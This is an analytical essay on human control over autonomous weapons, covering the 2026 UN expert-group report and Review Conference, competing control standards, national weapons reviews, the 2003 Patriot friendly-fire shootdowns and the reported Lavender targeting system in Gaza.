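The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The central phrase is now "control and human judgement", and "context-appropriate" does not appear in the chair's summary of the requirement. Delegates argued hard over the word order. Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep "human judgement and control", because in the new order "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a state could argue that the machine may exercise control. That reading is plausible, since software that keeps a drone inside a boundary does control it.

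The standard remained flexible after the term "context-appropriate" was removed. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated just before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control. No delegation responded in that session, although the chair had offered everyone the floor.

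Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the chair's draft of June 2026 and found that many safeguards had gone, including:

- a ban on using the weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires
- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work
- a cap on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously
- a bar on materially changing a weapon's targets or mission parameters unless a human makes or approves the change
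- a review of later changes to a weapon's targeting functions

Türkiye was still interpreting a subparagraph on mission parameters hours before the adoption, so some language on the subject may have survived in another form. The limits on target types, duration and area also appear to have survived. On September 3, In den Bosch said one of the measures was essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, which had suggested those limits.

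Traceability is the most serious loss for anyone who wants to check an attack afterwards. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined it for the delegates as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which is much of what an engagement record would hold. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. Türkiye added that it is unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. These are reasonable worries about prediction and explanation, but they are weak objections to keeping a log, since a navy can record what its missile did without being able to explain why. The chair tried to save the disputed terms on September 3 by adding explanations, but the terms were gone by the following night.

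The report defines the weapons it covers more precisely. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the definition, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operator. The chair also recorded an understanding that the people planning or carrying out an attack must have picked out the "specific group of targets" themselves. This matches the Pentagon's distinction between a column of tanks and a model of tank.

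### What governments decided in November

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described both plans and reported that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

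Neither plan won consensus. On November 21, after an all-night session, the conference told the expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, quotes the mandate as "to elaborate by consensus". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), governments put off deciding whether the result will be a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, or a non-binding framework. The experts are to recommend which once they have a text.

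The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had accepted that human control is important for complying with that law, but said that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach, each state would set its own required level of control and decide whether it had met it. Britain's delegate at the same meeting warmly welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not say whether the outcome should be binding.

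The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward". Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how the group willing to use the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes even the weakened final report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

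Under the consensus rule, the same governments can block a binding text again in 2028. A majority of states could leave and write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. States roughly have to choose between strict rules that the main producers ignore and loose rules that they accept. Loose rules would still have some value if they made states record their decisions, so the loss of the traceability language matters.

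### Three designs and one drone

There are other proposals for making the standard less open-ended, and an example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a drone circles for two hours over a district 20 kilometres across, looking for truck-mounted air-defence radars, and dives on the first one that matches a stored profile. An officer sets the area, time and target type before launch, and nobody looks at the radar before the drone hits it. The December draft would probably allow this drone if its expected effects were lawful and someone could switch it off.

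**Control over individual attacks.** Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. The focus on individual attacks is important because, under the law of war, people must judge for each attack whether the target is lawful and how much harm the strike will do. If a month of hunting across a province counts as one attack, a single decision at the start covers strikes that nobody could have foreseen. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes called for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

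The drone would probably fail this test because the officer made one decision for the whole district, where one radar may stand in an empty field and another beside a clinic. An investigator could check the size of the area, the length of the search and whether the drone had a recall link, but would find it much harder to show how well the officer understood the district. The boundary of an "individual attack" is also open to argument, since armies often treat several strikes in one operation as a single attack. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), Article 36 still saw the chair's draft as a chance to build agreement on the rules a treaty would need.

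The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports the UN draft's language on human judgement and control, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two firmer terms. One would ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence or approach can trigger, or whose stored target profile represents people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Earlier drafts contained a version of this restriction, but the chair's July draft did not.

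The second limit exists because some objects are lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be attacked, but an hour later it may be carrying commuters, and a drone launched in between would not detect the change. A tank's status does not change in this way. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

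The radar-hunting drone would pass these two tests. If an engineer added a profile for men carrying rifles, the drone would become illegal, however small its area and however closely someone supervised it. An inspector with access to the software could look for that profile without guessing what anyone was thinking. Even without access, wreckage often shows what kind of object a weapon hit. However, the ban does not protect the radar's crew, who may die in the strike, because the profile represents their truck rather than them. The ban may also be too broad in some cases. A gun guarding a fenced minefield that no civilian can enter might endanger few people except soldiers, though some of them could be trying to surrender. States did not add the ban to the text, and ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, called for it again less than two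 weeks after the conference.

**A high default with agreed exceptions.** Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, set out a third model in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They rank human involvement on a scale, with a person examining and choosing the target at the top. At the next level, software proposes targets and a person chooses among them or approves one. Below that, the person has only a short time to veto an attack, and at the bottom the weapon acts without human involvement. A high level applies by default, but states may agree to exceptions for particular uses. Whether an exception is justified depends on the mission and target, the surroundings, and how the weapon senses and acts. These factors are close to the four variables, but governments would weigh them together in advance rather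 than leaving this to a commander during the attack.

The most natural exception is defence against incoming missiles, where a person supervises and can veto. The radar-hunting drone is an offensive weapon, and its operator has time to review a strike, so the operator would have to look at the radar and approve the strike unless states agreed otherwise. An outsider could look up the exceptions and check the log for an approval, but could not tell from the log how carefully the operator had looked.

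This model avoids the objection that a uniform rule would leave ships defenceless, because missile defence can have its own rule. The difficulty is getting governments to agree on the exceptions. If the default came into force before the list was complete, it would outlaw defences that dozens of countries already use, so no navy would accept it. But if every exception needed consensus, the list could take many years, judging by the Geneva talks.

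| Design | Result for the drone | What an outsider could check | What would stay hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | Probably allowed | Whether the drone kept to its limits on target, time and area | Whether the limits were tight enough |
| Article 36 | Probably needs a smaller area, a shorter search or human approval | The area, the time and any recall link | Whether the officer knew enough, and where one attack ended |
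| Red Cross | Passes the two added tests, but banned if it also seeks people | The stored target profiles and the object hit | Whether people could foresee the effects on those nearby |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Needs approval of the target unless states agree an exception | Whether an exception applies and whether someone approved | Whether the approver really examined the target |

Many of these checks need files that armies keep secret, so some researchers are developing records that one state could verify without seeing another's data. The Red Cross's two terms are the easiest to enforce because a breach depends on what the weapon searches for rather than on how well someone exercised judgement. They don't settle how much judgement a lawful attack on a radar needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would give more guidance on that question, and a treaty could include both.

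### National legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The state conducts this review itself. Usually lawyers in the defence ministry or armed forces take evidence from engineers, doctors and weapons testers, and they may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions. The state does not have to submit the review to any international body, and no outsider has a right to appeal against it.

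Not every state has the same duty to review weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Türkiye has not ratified it either, and told the expert group in September 2026 that each country will conduct the reviews mentioned in the final report according to its own obligations.

States seldom publish the results of their weapons reviews, and the protocol doesn't require them to. A review may describe a weapon's range, its weaknesses and the conditions in which its sensors fail, which would be useful to an enemy. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye added that nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Much of this secrecy is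 justified, but a government could publish the date of a review, the version of the weapon and the broad conditions of approval without helping an enemy much. That would at least let a court or legislature ask whether soldiers had used the weapon within those conditions.

Reviews also work badly for weapons that change. A rifle stays much the same for ten years after lawyers approve it, but the drone's recognition software may change every few weeks as engineers retrain it on new images. Suppose lawyers approved a version that almost never confused a military radar with a weather radar, and an update then helped it find camouflaged radars but also made that mistake more common. The approval would be based on an error rate that no longer applied. The problem is worse if the weapon learns during a mission, because nobody has tested the version that attacks.

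A full legal review after every update would overwhelm the lawyers, and most updates are harmless. The December draft offered a sensible compromise by saying that states should review changes that significantly affect a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. The final report dropped this provision. States bound by Article 36 may still have to review a weapon that has changed enough to count as new, but they must decide for themselves when that is. They could make the decision less arbitrary by running the same tests after each update and starting a legal review if the error rate changed.

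Sari also points out that a modern weapon may take data from one sensor, have it analysed by software elsewhere and receive its target from a third place, and that the combination can change from attack to attack. The expert group's definition covers components "operating together", so a surveillance aircraft or data centre might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can supply one with data. Reviewers would then have to examine equipment that isn't a weapon, or guess in advance which combinations soldiers will use. Earlier drafts used the narrower idea of "functional integration", which covered only components that a weapon needed to work. The chair believed the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

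### Does existing law already supply the test?

Russia and Türkiye respond to all these proposals by arguing that the law of war needs no supplement. It applies to every weapon and already imposes the three duties in Crootof's floor, on distinction, excessive harm and precautions. In their view, if the radar-hunting drone hits a clinic, investigators can ask whether the officer chose a lawful target and took feasible precautions without needing a separate theory of human control. Russia adds that autonomy might make attacks less harmful, in which case extra restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths.

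The argument is right that a new phrase won't replace those duties. Existing law helps investigators a good deal when a weapon plainly cannot tell a tank from a school bus, but less when the weapon usually can. Whether the officer took feasible precautions then depends on how long the drone should have searched, over what area, and whether someone should have checked the target first. The proposed limits would settle those questions in advance.

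The debate over the deleted ban on unforeseeable effects also suggests that governments disagree about what existing law requires. Austria told the group that the ban fully reflected current law and that no delegation had objected to it for years. The United States wanted to delete it as a repetition because another paragraph already required lawful use. Israel wanted to weaken it because, in its view, the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but not to foresee a weapon's effects. An officer who launches a drone without being able to foresee its effects would break the law under Austria's interpretation, but might not under Israel's.

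## Patriot missile shootdowns in 2003

During the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air and missile defence system supervised by human operators, and soldiers were at the controls both times. Several inquiries then examined why their supervision had failed.

### Two ways of firing

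A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station staffed by two soldiers. The computer calculates each object's height, speed and path, classifies the object and displays a symbol for it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a missile defence system that the United States built in the 1970s for nuclear war. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The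 Army was pleased with the results and made automatic mode its normal way of operating Patriot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but his warning had no effect.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

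The British board of inquiry found many contributory causes (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

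The crew could check very little else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no view of the wider air traffic. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning separately from its headquarters. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

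The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that they had less than ten seconds. The two may have started counting at different points, but the difference matters because a minute might have been enough for a radio call. It is also unclear whether the crew were deciding to launch the missile or to stop it. In the British account they launched it, but Hawley blames automatic mode for both losses, and in that mode their decision would have been whether to stop it.

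The crew could have helped most by waiting. The board concluded that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready.

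On 2 April a battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command post agreed. Seconds later another battery also detected it and concluded that the missile was heading for that battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a summary by Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, which found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Riggs, who was embedded with the battalion as a reporter and also drew on Army sources, writes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the display also made the threat look real, showing a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the position of one of the batteries, Echo.

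Agreement between batteries is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. Theodore Postol, a missile defence expert at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together were picking up one another's signals. If so, the same interference may have caused both the false track and its apparent confirmation.

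The officer directing the battalion's air battle then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the officer meant only to prepare and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. According to Central Command's summary, however, the command post ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the added safeguard triggered the launch without anyone deciding to fire. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

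The crew could have opened a display of the target's flight data, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the interceptors launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery also had orders to fire at the other F/A-18 in White's formation. Its officers had more time because they were further from the front. They held fire to study the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The account rests on unnamed Army sources, but it suggests that people could catch the system's mistakes when they had time to check and were willing to delay carrying out an order.

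### Why supervision added so little

Patriot units operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. American Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 sorties, but those two cases made up 18 percent of the units' 11 engagements. A system can therefore classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the objects it identifies as targets. Crews needed to know how often those identifications were wrong, but training them to trust the system taught them something closer to its error rate across all sorties.

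The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also criticised the IFF system and the poor links between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

The problems predated the invasion. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, the Pentagon had reported "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. In a later exercise with simulated missiles, Patriot would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. Riggs described an internal Army report saying that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

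In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They concluded that designers had automated most of the work and left operators to handle whatever the machine could not, without checking that they could. Tests had exposed the classification errors, but the training courses never included this information. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and assessed them on set drills. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which said that, after 12 years of concentrating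 on ballistic missiles, the officers in charge of firing had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

Hawley saw automation bias in the shootdowns, but put most of the blame on decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. That seems right, because a more attentive soldier in the Tornado battery would still have had no unencrypted codes, no view of the wider airspace and little practice in recognising false alarms.

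The Patriot crews already worked under a flexible standard. Hawley writes that automated air defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials and developers accepted little more than "a warm body" at the control station as meeting it. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

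Investigators could reach these conclusions without knowing exactly what the operators were thinking. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses in both countries. It could establish which codes the battery lacked, which radio links were missing and what the crew had learned to do. This evidence about the operators' judgment is indirect but strong, because they could not have weighed information they never had.

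The F/A-18 shootdown is less well documented. None of the electronic data recorders in White's case were working, according to Riggs, who had heard soldiers complain that the devices often broke and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. The lack of data may be why public accounts still disagree about whether anyone ordered the launch.

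### Who took the blame

Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. A spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18 shootdown either. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

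One person came close to punishment. An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. Central Command's statement suggests that the officer never received the reprimand.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a way to think about such cases. It argues that the nearest operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank.

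The Patriot inquiries fit this idea only in part. The recommended reprimand fits because it singled out an officer working with a badly designed safeguard. But the official findings attributed the shootdowns to a combination of software, rules, training and communications, and the operators were not punished. Elish is mainly concerned with public perceptions of blame and expects the effect to be strongest soon after a well-publicised accident, so these findings do not refute the idea. They appeared about 14 months after the Tornado shootdown and 20 months after the F/A-18 shootdown, which left time for a fuller explanation.

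Blame first fell on the dead Tornado crew rather than on anyone operating the Patriot. Riggs reports that Echo Battery first heard that the crew were at fault, and according to later news stories, they had failed to switch on their IFF. The Ministry of Defence board rejected that explanation, finding that the navigator had not turned the IFF off deliberately or by accident.

The Tornado's loss is a clearer example of an accountability gap. The Patriot crew obeyed the rules, and the British board found that the rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The public findings identify nobody who was held accountable for writing those rules, relying on automatic mode or leaving known classification errors in place. Witnesses may speak more freely to an inquiry that does not look for culprits, and the British board credited American cooperation for the accuracy of its account. But it should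 still be possible to hold an organisation accountable for a bad rule without punishing the soldiers who followed it.

### The argument from speed

Waiting for human approval to fire at incoming missiles can lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is the main reason the Pentagon exempts some supervised defences from senior review. Despite the criticism, Hawley accepts this argument in the case of large salvos of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. Operators who distrust the machine too much can also intervene when they should not.

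In 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans after a Patriot battery failed to track it. The congressional investigators' report quoted by The Register (2004) attributed the failure to a software fault, so the attack shows the harm a missed missile can do, but not the harm a slow operator can do. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them hurt anyone. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits the system with saving many lives. Commanders said one interception had protected a site with 4,000 soldiers. If even one of those missiles would have hit a crowded camp, Patriot saved far more people than it killed.

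After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This made Patriot less useful against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for such approval. Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq had no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

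This is a strong argument against requiring higher approval for every shot, but it doesn't justify the way the Army used Patriot in 2003. Nine missile engagements in 30 days was not a saturation attack. The batteries could have reserved automatic mode for such an attack and checked a target's speed when only one or two missiles appeared. Patriot's design made this harder, because automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to intervene. Part of the apparent conflict between speed and judgment therefore resulted from an engineering choice.

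A flexible standard should have led to closer supervision, because the sky was crowded with friendly aircraft, Iraq was firing few missiles, and tests had revealed the classification errors. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders adopted a standby procedure, but it confused the officer who had to use it. Adjusting human involvement to the circumstances is dangerous if crews have not practised the new arrangement. A rule that a human must approve each shot might not have saved the Tornado either, since the Patriot crew did choose to fire, according to the British account.

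### What changed

The Army gave battalions satellite radios for voice and data links with higher headquarters, and revised Patriot's software to identify and classify objects better. It also began adding a larger team, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, this team would take over firing decisions from the two people in the battery's van. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise Patriot shots. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off, and for a cockpit warning on the Tornado whenever its IFF failed.

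The improvements were limited. Hawley reported that when the Army tested the new software with soldiers, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. A decade later, Hawley found that training courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

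This was partly because the Army treated faulty equipment and faulty training differently. If a test exposed a problem with the equipment, its managers had to plan a fix, and an independent evaluator monitored their progress. If the problem was training, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but believed it had no authority to make them respond.

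## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza

Lavender was a decision-support system that reportedly gave Israeli officers the names of suspected militants in Gaza. Unlike Patriot, it could not fire anything, and people decided whether to bomb the suspects. Those officers did not have a missile coming at them, so the usual argument for reducing human involvement was much weaker.

Most public knowledge of the system comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find people to kill. The article names none of them, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

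### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed suspected militants at home only if they were senior. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence about the person's role, find the address and establish when the person was there. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Officers could do these checks for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never routinely tracked.

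Lavender was meant to fill that gap. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests some characteristics for this kind of machine, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the rating at which a person became a potential target. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said they lowered it on days when they ran out of targets.

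For about two weeks Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that it had identified a link to Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. After that, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. According to the officers, these steps followed for a junior suspect:

1. An officer checked that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target.
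2. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the suspect seemed to have entered the family home.
3. The army compared an estimate of the civilians in the house with a fixed limit.
4. The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb, because commanders did not want to spend expensive guided ones on junior suspects.

The first check could catch a mistake only if Lavender had picked a woman. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The lists also included police officers, civil defence workers and people with the same name as a militant. The estimated number of civilians was often wrong. Officers did not always confirm that the suspect was still at home, so some bombs killed a family when the suspect was somewhere else.

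Junior staff could also make large decisions alone. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," the officer told Abraham.

### Civilian deaths and the target's rank

For junior suspects, one officer put the limit at 20 civilian deaths per target and another at 15. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and later rose again. For battalion and brigade commanders, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. One officer said the army accepted about 300 in an attack on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. Abraham compares this with the American campaign against the Islamic State, in which the limit for a low-level commander was typically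 zero. An American general recalled needing special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

So the reported standard did change with the type of target and the accepted risk to civilians. Identity checks also varied with rank, which is harder to defend. One officer argued that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". But the harm from a mistaken identification doesn't depend on the rank of the militant the army thought it had found. If it mistakes a police officer for a junior fighter and bombs the house, up to 20 other people may die for no military gain. The limit on civilian deaths depended on the target being a militant, so a weak identity check undermined it too.

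The officers said the army applied one fixed cap on expected civilian harm to every junior suspect, whatever the person's importance, instead of weighing the expected harm against the military advantage in each attack. Such a cap can protect civilians if commanders still have to justify each strike that falls below it, but the officers said commanders did not have to do so.

### The Israeli reply

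The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts, and posted the reply on its website. The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database", which cross-references intelligence sources to keep information about members of armed groups up to date, and says it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says such tools only help analysts, who under IDF directives must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's further restrictions.

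The IDF also says that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military advantage and expected civilian harm, rather than an assessment by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It says that commanders base this assessment on what they know before the strike, and argues that nobody should judge them by the results. It considers members of an organised armed group lawful targets and says that this policy did not change during the war.

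In its reply, the IDF defends unguided bombs as standard equipment, which trained pilots release at a point the aircraft calculates, and says the clear majority of munitions used were precision-guided. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools, which Abraham's sources confirmed to some degree. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with an extra sentence calling some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributing others to a flawed understanding of IDF directives and the law.

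Much of the reply describes what the directives require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives, or if someone senior relaxed them for junior suspects. An officer whom Abraham calls A. said the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high limits on civilian deaths, which makes the second explanation more likely, at least for those limits.

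The army's denial that any software predicts who is a militant directly contradicts Abraham's reporting, and evidence from inside the army also counts against it. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The unit ranked the results, chose a threshold and used the system in May 2021. The lecturer also stressed that people make the decisions. The lecture concerned an earlier operation, so it can't show how officers used such a system after October 7.

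Whether Lavender counts as AI is less important than how carefully officers checked the names. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military technology should specify the system and its use instead of relying on the label "AI". If officers had instead chosen people to bomb by their position in an ordinary database, they would have needed to check the names just as carefully.

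### 206 hours and 3,700 names

Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, reviewing every name would take about 206 hours, so ten people could finish in two long days. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly ten days for 50 people working 12-hour shifts. A large army could probably have managed that, although a proper check might take hours per name. B. reported reviewing dozens of targets a day, and even 90 checks of 20 seconds each would take only half an hour.

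The hurry seems to have come partly from demand for targets. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the military's chief of staff said the air force had hit 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

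An error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 wrong names, but that figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, for example, the true rate could plausibly have been between 7 and 14 percent by chance alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The threshold creates more uncertainty than the sampling does. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total depended on where officers set the threshold. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate was probably higher on days when officers needed more names.

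The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the officer did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

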